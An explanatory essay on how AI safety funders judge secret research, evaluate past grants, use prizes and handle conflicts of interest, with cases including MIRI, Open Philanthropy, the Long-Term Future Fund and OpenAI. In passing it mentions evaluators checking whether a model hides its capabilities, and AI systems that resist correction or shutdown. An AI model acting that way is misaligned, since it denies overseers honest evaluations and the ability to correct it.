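That December, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed AI safety charities every year for other donors argued that funding secret work on trust invites charlatans, while refusing to fund it rewards researchers for publishing things they believe are dangerous. The reviewer thought that secrecy might well be necessary but didn't want to give money to people merely because they said they were doing good. MIRI's silence could also mean that it had produced nothing worth publishing or was enjoying the feeling of having secrets. A few large donors could have read the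 private work and vouched for it to everyone else, but the reviewer had not heard of any such arrangement at MIRI.

A researcher who published most of their MIRI-funded work replied that donors could judge an organisation by its public output alone and treat the rest as overhead. This is a fair rule for a group that publishes a lot. MIRI published very little in 2018, so the rule would have made it look extremely expensive and would have counted none of the private research that MIRI considered its most promising.

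Open Philanthropy, which was in the best position to ask for a private look, increased its support.

| Date | Grant to MIRI | Period | How Open Philanthropy settled the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Renewal likely after a year | Staff decision after the review of five results |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff decision after one very positive outside review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including a top-up that November | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
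| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

The four grants total $14.6 million, and Open Philanthropy awarded 71% of that, about $10.4 million, after MIRI announced its policy. MIRI (2019) put its total support from Open Philanthropy at $1.4 million in 2018 and about $2.31 million in 2019. According to MIRI (2020), the newest grant and the remainder of the previous one raised that support to $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021.

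The published explanations became much shorter as the grants grew. The 2016 assessment ran to several thousand words. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) described the basic pros and cons as similar to those in earlier write-ups and said that a committee decided the amount. Open Philanthropy used nearly the same sentence in 2020. Neither page mentions a review of the private research or discusses the new policy.

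Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. The members read material that the grantees submitted, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Each grant was the average of their votes. Averaging lets one member's unusual opinion affect the grant. If four members vote for $1 million and a fifth for $6 million, the grantee gets $2 million, twice what most of them wanted.

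Open Philanthropy set up the committee because it felt it was not providing enough accountability, oversight and vetting for organisations that depended so heavily on its money. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. It closed the committee in February 2022 and handed the work to two of its teams.

MIRI's growth accounts for most of the increase. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget with $1.25 million a year, which implies a budget of around $2.5 million. By 2020 it was giving $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of a budget of about $7.3 million. The budget had almost tripled, while the share Open Philanthropy paid had risen by a fifth. A funder that pays a roughly constant share of costs gives more whenever the grantee plans to spend more, whether or not anyone has learned that the work is good.

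Other funders gave less. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, granted $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had predicted. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000.

### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI told donors that it was making steady progress but disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's view that the private project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They thought it was moving too slowly compared with the rest of AI. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the research, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted clearer plans before making its case to donors.

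The announcement came eight months after Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI, with more than a year of the grant left. Nobody outside had forced MIRI to make it. A group that wanted only to keep its donors happy could have reported steady progress for another year, so the announcement is decent evidence that MIRI was honest with its donors. It is not evidence that the donors had chosen well, though they were always betting on work that had a low chance of success.

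Soares could not say whether the project failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. This is an extreme form of the principal–agent problem, since even the agent did not know what had gone wrong. If MIRI had published the research, outsiders might have worked out the cause, and another group considering the same approach would know whether to avoid it.

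### What an expert's approval is worth

Confidential expert review is the most obvious remedy. The funder picks a competent expert, who promises secrecy, reads the work and reports only a judgement. The value of that judgement depends on how often the expert is wrong.

Suppose a funder thinks a private project has a 30% chance of being valuable and consults a fairly good reviewer, who approves 80% of valuable projects but also 40% of worthless ones. Out of 1,000 such projects, the reviewer would approve 240 of the 300 valuable ones and 280 of the 700 worthless ones. The probability that an approved project is valuable is therefore 240 / (240 + 280), or 46%, so it is still more likely to be worthless than valuable.

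A second reviewer with the same accuracy then examines the 520 approved projects independently. This reviewer approves 192 of the 240 valuable ones (80%) and 112 of the 280 worthless ones (40%), which raises the probability that an approved project is valuable to 192 / 304, or 63%. If the second reviewer copies the first, all 520 projects pass and the probability stays at 46%. If the second reviewer copies half the time and judges independently the other half, it rises only to 52%.

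Copying is hard to spot because a second reviewer's approval looks the same whether or not they did any work. Mowshowitz warns donors about "information cascades", in which each person gives partly because others have given. MIRI had at least four institutional funders in 2020, and a small donor might have counted four independent approvals. If some of those funders had relied on Open Philanthropy's judgement, or on the same few advisers and friends, the number of independent approvals was smaller.

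A favourable review is also weaker evidence if it was selected from several. Suppose a grantee privately consults three independent reviewers of this quality and shows the funder only one approval. At least one of the three will approve 99% of valuable projects and 78% of worthless ones, so the approval raises the probability that the project is valuable only from 30% to 35%. A funder that keeps looking until it finds an enthusiast weakens its own evidence in the same way, unless it also counts the people who were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy did count them in 2017, which is why it stayed sceptical.

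Different error rates could justify the funder's decision to take the one excellent review so seriously. Suppose MIRI was right that even valuable work of this kind rarely impresses anyone, so that a demanding reviewer approves only 10% of valuable projects and 1% of worthless ones. A rejection then lowers the probability that a project is valuable only from 30% to 28%, but an approval raises it to 81%. But nobody has measured these rates, so a funder who already likes a group can assume that critics don't understand its work and admirers do.

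Review is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the grant costs $1 million and the work is worth $3 million if valuable and nothing otherwise. The funder should then pay for the work only if the chance that it is valuable exceeds one in three. It should decline if that chance is 30%, as it is before review, but fund if an approval raises it to 46%. If the funder pays only for approved projects, it gains an average of $200,000 per project reviewed (0.3 × 0.8 × $3 million, minus 0.52 × $1 million), so it could spend up to that amount on each review.

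Now suppose that valuable work is worth $20 million. Funding makes sense if the work has more than a 5% chance of being valuable. One rejection lowers that chance only to 12.5%, so the funder should pay even if a single reviewer rejects the work. A second independent rejection would lower it to 4.5%, which is too low to justify funding. A funder who thinks success would be very valuable can therefore rationally keep paying after bad reviews, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016, but it should be able to say how many bad reviews would make it stop.

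### Judging the people instead

When funders can't see the work, they tend to look at the people doing it. The easiest way to learn about the work itself is to ask for a private report. MIRI's 2019 and 2020 updates were unusually frank for public documents, and a private version could have gone into more detail. But the grantee decides what goes in the report, and even a sincere author can be wrong, as when MIRI reported steady progress a year before it gave up.

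A funder can form its own impression by visiting the team. Talking to junior researchers without their managers can reveal whether people are working, whether they agree about their goals and whether anyone is unhappy. However, visits reveal effort much better than quality, because a team can work long hours on a bad idea and explain it enthusiastically.

References can help a funder judge the quality of private research, but secrecy limits who can give them. The people who know the work best are current and former colleagues, who have usually promised to keep its details confidential and may be friends of the people they are judging. Neutral experts have not seen the work, but they can say whether a researcher is capable and whether the general approach is plausible. They may also contradict each other, and 80,000 Hours notes that the grantmaker then has to know enough to decide whom to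 trust.

Staff quality is a reasonable guide to whether a team could succeed, but exceptionally able people also pursue bad ideas. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, mostly in private. A strong team that never publishes also loses the chance to have outsiders point out its mistakes.

A track record is better evidence because it consists of actual results, but it becomes a poorer guide with each further year of secrecy. The work that impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewer was a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, while the private project involved building new software systems, largely in the programming language Haskell. Success at the first did not guarantee success at the second.

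### Milestones and small grants

A funder and grantee can agree on milestones in advance, and a trusted outsider can confirm privately whether the grantee has reached them. This would have suited MIRI. Soares wrote that many of its staff had models of "what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". They could have given a funder a sealed list of those feats in 2018, and a reviewer could have checked in 2019 whether they had achieved them, without publishing any of the research.

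Milestones are a poor measure of progress when the grantee chooses easy ones or when the research rightly changes direction. Holding a team to its original list would punish it for learning, but the list is worthless if the team can rewrite it at will. A sensible compromise is to let the team change the list but keep every version, so that a reviewer can see whether the targets always move just before the team would have missed them.

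Small renewable grants limit how much a funder can lose, but they work badly when each renewal depends on an unreliable review. If the reviewer in the example must approve a project three years in a row, and each year's judgement is independent, only 6% of worthless projects keep their funding (0.4³), but only 51% of valuable ones do (0.8³). Grantees will also tend to choose work that looks good within a year. Research that needs five years without visible results, as MIRI believed its own did, is the least likely to keep its funding.

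A funder could avoid some of this by guaranteeing three years of funding and asking for one serious private review halfway through. The review would decide what happened after the three years but could not end the grant early, so staff would have time to find other jobs if the funding stopped. For Open Philanthropy's three-year grant of 2017, the review would have fallen in early 2019, when Open Philanthropy was deciding on the first grant under MIRI's new policy.

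### Testing models under an AI company's terms

A funded group cannot always choose what to disclose. In August 2025, METR, a philanthropically supported nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had carried out under a non-disclosure agreement. METR said in the report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, and that this was not true of the other reports on METR's website.

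In return, METR received benefits that included access to some of the model's written reasoning, which helps an evaluator see whether a model is hiding what it can do. Refusing all such terms would leave an evaluator knowing less about the models it tests, but an evaluator that accepted any terms could end up endorsing conclusions that the company had edited.

METR disclosed that OpenAI could have blocked or changed the text, but not whether it had done so. A funder can ask questions whose answers would reveal no company secrets. Did the company request changes to the conclusions? Could the evaluator have published a finding that the model was unsafe? If the company had refused to allow that, would the evaluator have said publicly that it had withdrawn? The evaluator's agreement with the company may forbid some answers, so a funder would do better to ask before the evaluator signs it. At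 that point the funder can make its grant conditional on the right to publish a short overall verdict, even if the evidence stays private.

If an evaluator needs the company's consent to publish and publishes only favourable reports, the models may all have been acceptable, or the company may have blocked the unfavourable reports. A public list of evaluations started, with or without results, would help outsiders tell which.

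### Whom does secrecy protect?

The case for secrecy is strongest for dangerous results, such as an idea that makes powerful AI easier to build, because they can't be withdrawn once published. If a result turns out to be harmless, MIRI could still publish it a few years late. Secrecy may also improve the research. MIRI's staff reported that they had been avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea there might prove dangerous, and that their discussions ranged more widely in closed retreats. This is only their own impression, but it is plausible, since people also hold back awkward questions in public meetings.

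The objection to withholding research is that it also protects weak work from criticism. MIRI's policy was open to this objection because only two of its five reasons concerned danger. The other three concerned speed, focus and the low value of unfinished ideas to outsiders. Those are respectable reasons for a researcher to spend less time writing papers, but they don't explain why withholding the results would make the public safer. Because the policy withheld all results by default, outsiders could not tell which were dangerous and which were merely unpolished.

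None of the five reasons rules out a confidential reader, either. Soares himself mentioned sharing findings with selected groups, and MIRI had already shown logical induction to two of Open Philanthropy's people before it was ready for the public. The danger argument justifies keeping results from strangers, but it gives a large funder much less reason to pay for several years of research without having anyone examine it. Every extra reader does add some risk of a leak.

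A funder could test a group's claim that its results are too dangerous to publish by having a reviewer read a random sample of them, as an auditor samples invoices. Suppose a group has withheld 50 results and the reviewer picks ten at random. If the reviewer thinks eight could safely be public, the group is probably withholding far more than it needs to. If all ten look dangerous, that gives some support to its caution. Random selection matters because a group that chooses its own examples, as MIRI did with its best work in 2016, will pick those that support its case.

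## Does anyone check whether past grants worked?

Funders review a grantee's past work when the grantee asks for more money, but they rarely publish what they find. They may never review the work of a grantee that doesn't apply again. Most public evidence on finished grants comes from a few outsiders, funders' accounts of their own successes, and the reports of one small fund that has now closed.

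A retrospective evaluation examines what a finished grant achieved. If the grant paid someone to write a textbook, the evaluator first checks that the book exists, then asks experts whether it is good. Finally, the evaluator estimates the grant's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If the author would have written the same book in their spare time, the grant achieved very little, even if the book is good.

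### Several funders, one result

Counterfactual impact is hardest to estimate when several funders back the same group. Suppose three funders each give $1 million to a training programme that produces 30 good researchers. If the programme needed all $3 million, each funder can truthfully claim all 30 researchers, because the programme would not have existed without its grant, and their claims add up to 90. If the programme could have run just as well on $2 million, no single funder made a difference, and their claims add up to zero.

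The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit among funders by averaging what each one adds when it joins, across every possible order of joining. In both versions of the example, it credits each funder with ten researchers, and these credits add up to the correct total. But a donor deciding whether to give again still needs to know which version is true, because in the second it could have spent its $1 million elsewhere without harming the programme.

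In practice, a grant's effect can be hard to measure. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave money to Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, partly because Ought got almost all its income from two sources and wanted to add others. The fund also understood that Ought was held back more by hiring than by money. The grant may therefore have made Ought more independent without producing more research, in which case an evaluator who counted its papers would have missed the effect. The British government's Alignment Project has so many funders that credit is hard to assign. UK AISI lists at least eight backers for the project, which has announced its first 60 grants, and every backer can claim credit if one of those grants leads to a breakthrough.

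### Sempere's evaluation

One outsider, Nuño Sempere, tried to evaluate a whole batch of grants. His *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers two of the fund's rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, so that grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest, which left 23.

He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field post their work, and mostly did not contact anyone. He did this to keep the cost down and to see how much an outsider could find out. He compared what he found with what each grant was supposed to achieve.

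| How the grant turned out | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| About as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Somewhat disappointing | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Failed | $110,000 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| **All grants evaluated** | **$803,650** | | **23** | |

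Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40%, which matches the result of counting the five excluded grants as failures (39% by number, 33% by money). The six grants he could learn little about make more difference, since the rate would rise from 48% to 74% if all of them went well. Those six were also larger, averaging about $48,000 each against $30,000 for the rest. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

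Sempere published two of his assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and rated the grant more successful than expected. Miles also earned around $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund could not take all the credit for the videos. Nobody had measured whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or donor, which Sempere thought was probably the deciding question.

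For the other example, a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, Sempere relied mostly on the organiser's account. The organiser said that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020 and that the centre now ran 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere noted that the centre was difficult for a non-Russian to evaluate, and rated the grant as successful as expected.

The table is a poor guide to whether the fund chose well, because it doesn't measure how large the successes were. A hits-based fund with one enormous success and 22 failures could have done far more good than this one, but its table would look terrible. Sempere found his result intuitively disappointing, then added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One could also argue that a fund for speculative projects should fail more often. We can't tell which of these views is right from the percentages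 alone.

His most useful finding for grantmakers is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. But a fund that favored applicants with this experience would mostly support people who could afford to start unpaid.

Sempere kept his grant-by-grant assessments private, apart from the two examples. He thought that most of the unsuccessful grantees had taken reasonable risks, that a bad public review might lead others to treat them poorly, and that some of his fairly speculative judgements could be wrong. These are good reasons to protect individuals who received $20,000 or $30,000, but they apply much less to an organisation with a staff and a budget of millions. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful, but donors can't check his ratings or see which kinds of project failed.

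### The successes that funders report

Funders also ask people why they chose their careers, which a web search can't show. Open Philanthropy has surveyed people who work on long-term risks, or seemed likely to, about what had drawn them in. It ran these surveys itself and decided whom to ask. The answers can show that a course or a book mattered to people who entered the field, but not who would have entered anyway, and they leave out everyone who took the same course and went into something else. Credit also gets counted twice, as it does among funders. If 100 people each say that both a course and a blog were essential to them, the course and the blog can each be credited with 100 recruits. Some respondents may also have hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy.

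Surveys are still better than anecdotes. Commenters on *Review of Past Grants*, a 2024 critique of the Long-Term Future Fund, argued about Universal Paperclips, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. More than 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody it had led to work on technical AI safety. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Both may have described their own acquaintances accurately.

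Coefficient's favourite evidence is the story of organisations it funded early, such as the training programme MATS. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. But it admits only about 4–7% of applicants, and the people it selects might well have found jobs in the field without the programme. A fairer test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 80 of 100 alumni and 50 of 100 of those applicants worked in the field, the programme would have added about 30 people.

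The claim that Coefficient made MATS possible is more plausible than most claims of this kind. In 2019 few other funders were looking for student side projects in AI safety, so a refusal could easily have ended MATS. But a comparison with Coefficient's other small early grants from those years is missing. If MATS was the only one of ten that grew, that is a good record for a hits-based funder, but it is much less impressive if there were 500. Coefficient's staff also know of successes they consider too sensitive to describe, and outsiders can give those hardly any weight.

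EA Funds similarly says that many great organisations and people received their first funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. The announcement gives the number of grants (more than 820) but not how many led to anything.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's reports

For a time, the Long-Term Future Fund explained its decisions more fully than almost any other funder in the field. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients, with the reasons for them. Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, answered questions on a public forum from readers, some of whom harshly criticized the grants. By November the managers were short of time, and Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, apologized for offering short explanations and said he hoped to write longer ones within weeks.

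In these write-ups, managers explained their reasons for a grant when they decided on it, but they seldom reported later how it had turned out. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) contains an exception. In a note added that June, a manager reassessed a grant of about $200,000 to Manifold, which runs prediction markets. The team was doing as well as expected or somewhat better, but money had become scarcer, and the manager was now less sure that the grant had been worth its cost. Such a note takes perhaps an hour to write, and donors learn more about a manager's judgement from it than from another page of reasons for a new grant.

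Giving What We Can, an outside group that advises donors, also evaluated the fund. It spends about ten researcher-days on each funder it evaluates. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it said the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to record its reasoning better and reply to applicants faster. It recommended the fund, partly because it knew of no clearly better alternative for reducing catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can mainly checked how the fund made decisions and did not measure what the grants had achieved.

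The fund's last narrative report covers May 2023 to March 2024. After that, donors had only a public database of grants. The fund also gave much less in 2025. Manifund counts 20 grants that year, down from 100–200 a year through 2024.

*Review of Past Grants* shows what the fund knew but did not publish. In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Two years later the grant had few visible results. The manager who evaluated it agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said they would probably not make it again, but added that most early-stage projects end this way. This is a single failure picked out by a critic, so it can't show how the fund's average grant did.

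According to answers to other questions, grantees sent the fund progress reports every six months, which its managers used when considering further grants. The fund had not tied the studio's payments to results, because doing so could double the time needed to evaluate an application and money was plentiful in 2022. It was also reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand what good progress meant. One participant wrote that better public retrospectives would be a top priority if there were more time.

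So the fund was already collecting much of the information an evaluation would need, but carrying one out would have taken money as well as time. A commenter suggested spending 2% of the grant budget on an external evaluator, which is $100,000 for a fund giving $5 million a year. A donor might reasonably prefer to spend that on three or four more grants, but the evaluation would do more good than those grants if it raised the average value of later grants by more than about 2%.

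### A new fund and a new record

The managers closed the fund in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that they had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and that some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. They did not hand the name to a new team because the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement".

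That is a fair reason, and it stops a new team from raising money on a reputation it hasn't earned. But it also leaves no current fund accountable for the 820 grants. Anyone who wants to assess the old managers' judgement now has to look at their work at Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where several of them plan to keep making grants part-time.

The change also interrupted outside scrutiny. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, 2025) had listed a new evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund among its next priorities. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (Giving What We Can, 2026) says the old evaluation can't be applied to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can approached eight possible funders and evaluators of work on catastrophic risks in 2026, and only a nuclear weapons policy fund was available and ready.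 The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have a record to examine.

EA Funds has promised more regular reporting from the new fund than donors got from the old one. It plans quarterly reports at first, with breakdowns by cause and grant size, some assessment of impact, and sample write-ups of what it funded and why. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. The first report is due before the end of 2026, and EA Funds asks donors to judge the fund by these reports once they exist. As of 1 November, Manifund could find no report, and no grants from the new fund in the public database. The missing grants are weak evidence of a problem, since the database had no third-quarter grants from any EA Funds programme.

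### Paying after the work is done

A funder can avoid some of these difficulties by waiting until the work exists and then paying for it. The Corrigibility Research Fund does this with part of its money. An AI system is corrigible if it doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the fund's manager, alignment researcher Max Harms, planned to give out at least $200,000 in 2026, about half as ordinary grants and half as prizes for research done that year. The fund paid $27,000 in prizes in July, announced another $48,000 at the end of September, and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

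Researchers don't have to apply for a prize. Harms monitors the places where they post their work and invites readers to send him suggestions. He argues that finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, and that the hope of a prize may get many people to think about the subject even though the fund pays only a few. The same work can win again later, so the fund can pay more as the work's value becomes clearer.

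Prizes reward work that is finished, visible and convincing to the judge. At this fund, that can include dissenting work, since Harms says in a comment under *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that he has set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility. But a prize doesn't show that the fund caused the work, because a paper finished before the fund existed would have existed without it. The benefit has to come from researchers who start new work because they expect future prizes, and Harms warns that the fund may not last.

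Researchers also need something to live on until the prize arrives. An earlier contest, AI Alignment Awards, received 118 submissions on corrigibility and a related problem. Seven won between $5,000 and $16,000 each, and five more won $1,000 each, so the average submission earned between about $340 and $990. That may persuade a salaried academic to spend a weekend on an idea, but it can't support someone who needs $20,000 to work on it for several months. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, that person would need a $200,000 prize to break even on average, which is more than the total the fund expects to pay in prizes in 2026.

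For the same reason, prizes can't pay for a new organisation's first salaries or for computing time that a researcher must buy before running an experiment. They also pay nothing for serious attempts that fail, although hits-based funders expect to finance many of those. Judges are also unlikely to learn about research that stays private, as most of MIRI's did after 2018.

Harms's answer is to start projects with ordinary grants and reward the successful ones with prizes. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that more than 100 applicants requested grants totaling around $2.5 million, and eight of them received $132,000. Harms thought many of the others deserved funding too.

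He would also welcome private investors, who could pay a researcher's costs in return for a share of any later prize. The prizes are probably too small for this at present. An investor who put $20,000 into a project with a one-in-four chance of winning would need a prize of $80,000 to break even, which is more than the fund's first two rounds of prizes combined. The investor would also have to predict which project would succeed, and prizes are meant to spare the funder from having to do that.

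## What conflicts of interest do funders and grantees have?

A grantmaker can misjudge a grant because the evidence is poor or because one answer would suit them better. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between someone's private interests and their official responsibilities. A person with such a conflict can still behave well, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have, and AI safety grants produce few results to check the decision against.

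Funders and grantees can have three main kinds of conflict of interest. A funder may own part of a company that its grantees study or want to regulate. Funders and grantees may be friends, spouses or former colleagues. A grantee may also depend on a funder it ought to criticise. No single remedy works for all three, since selling shares, for example, doesn't resolve a conflict that comes from a friendship.

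### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In early 2017 OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a much larger proposal, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years in general support and its head, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. The $30 million was eight times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI later that year.

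Open Philanthropy justified its grant to OpenAI more by the partnership between them than by the work the money would fund (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and Karnofsky's housemates, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

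Few funders would have disclosed this much, but the disclosure did not solve the main problem. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations most worth being close to, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. The advisers may well have been right, since OpenAI did become extremely important, but readers can't tell what those without ties to OpenAI thought. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety groups, but it did not report that anyone had stepped aside from the decision.

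Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board created a further conflict. A director owes loyalty and confidentiality to the organisation, while a funder has to decide whether to keep funding it. Open Philanthropy planned to assess after three years whether its involvement was helping OpenAI become a positive force for safety. Karnofsky would know more about that than anyone else at Open Philanthropy, but he also had the most reason to conclude that it was helping.

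The blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy's money did not matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously a respected safety funder's endorsement. By its count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A participant in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, described the seat as the kind of friendly invitation that young organisations often make to major backers, which would mean Open Philanthropy did not exactly buy it. Another participant pointed out that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes, which is why nobody has settled whether the grant was a good one.

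Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic. He is now married to Daniela Amodei and also works at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* So three of the four people in the 2017 disclosure now work for one of OpenAI's main competitors.

### Shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. Such a stake gives a funder a reason to go easy on that company and perhaps to be hard on its rivals.

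The temptation grows with the share of the funder's wealth at risk. Forbes India put Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. If they had funded a successful campaign for a law that reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, they would have lost $50 million. That is more than nearly any AI safety grant of the time, but only about 0.2% of the roughly $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and Good Ventures. An Anthropic founder with almost all their wealth in the company would have lost almost 10% of it. The couple no longer own the stake, which is probably worth several times more now if its new owner has kept it.

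Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The transfer prevents them from getting richer if Anthropic does well. But they already intended to give away the vast majority of their fortune, so most of the profit would probably have gone to charity anyway. For them, the main benefit of a rise in the share price was having more money to give, and they still get that benefit if they have a say in how the nonprofit spends the proceeds. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because the couple have not named the nonprofit.

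Neither they nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. Their wealth originally came from Meta, which also builds advanced AI models. Any Meta shares they still hold therefore create a similar conflict, which the 2025 transfer did not affect.

It is much less clear how large Tallinn's stake is, or whether he has made a similar arrangement. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) profiles him and Moskovitz among the founders and investors who are also paying to manage AI's effects. His giving often seems to go against his financial interest. Manifund lists speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities, and any of these could cost Anthropic money. Strict rules sometimes protect leading companies from newcomers, but that is more plausible for certification schemes, which large companies can afford more easily, than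 for a speed limit that would bind the leaders first.

### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient plans to donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to prevent a new conflict of interest. If it kept the shares, it would have a financial interest in companies that its AI policy grantees may want governments to regulate. Under the policy, announced in October 2026, Coefficient donates the shares immediately, so by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

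This is a stronger step than the 2025 transfer because the money goes to a charity with its own trustees and a single purpose, but that charity is also one of Coefficient's largest grantees. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $212 million contribution in August for the charity's bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, separate from any donated shares. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) promises another $2 billion for malaria over two years, some of which may go to the same charity.

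Suppose Coefficient plans to give the foundation $200 million next year, and the foundation sells donated shares for $50 million. If Coefficient then reduces its grant to $150 million, it has saved $50 million, as if it had sold the shares itself. If it still gives $200 million, the foundation has $250 million and Coefficient has gained nothing. The policy therefore removes the financial incentive only if Coefficient ignores the shares when it decides its other grants.

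The Against Malaria Foundation says it could use $4–5 billion of new funding over six years, so it could use both grants and the money from selling shares. Still, a funder that looks at a charity's unmet needs before each grant will tend to give less to one that has just sold valuable shares. Coefficient could address this by promising in advance not to count the shares when it assesses a charity's needs.

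Some incentives would remain even then. The staff who chose an investment will want it to succeed, and Coefficient wants to prevent malaria, so by its own values it still benefits when the shares rise. The words "by default" also allow exceptions. The policy covers Coefficient's new investments, not the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021.

### AI companies as safety funders

The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger conflict, because its endowment consists mostly of OpenAI shares. When those shares were worth about $130 billion, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion, ten times the $130 million in AI resilience grants it was finalising in June 2026. The foundation and OpenAI also have almost identical boards, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's resilience team. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI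 Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that some philanthropic leaders think the foundation's early grants do little to settle questions about its independence.

In 2026 the foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, for an early-warning system that looks for new outbreaks. The grant could create a conflict of interest because another division of SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers. SecureBio says the grant gives OpenAI and the foundation no control over what its staff say about any model, and that the two divisions have separate leaders and budgets.

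Some evidence suggests that this separation works. In April 2026, while the grant was still pending, the testing division published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that raised several concerns about its safeguards. The division's leaders knew about the grant, so they had a reason to delay or soften the assessment. But a single report can't rule out a gradual drift towards lenient assessments, which SecureBio sees as the real threat to its independence. OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for the assessment, as is common in AI testing. That payment is a closer tie than the grant because the money goes to the evaluators themselves.

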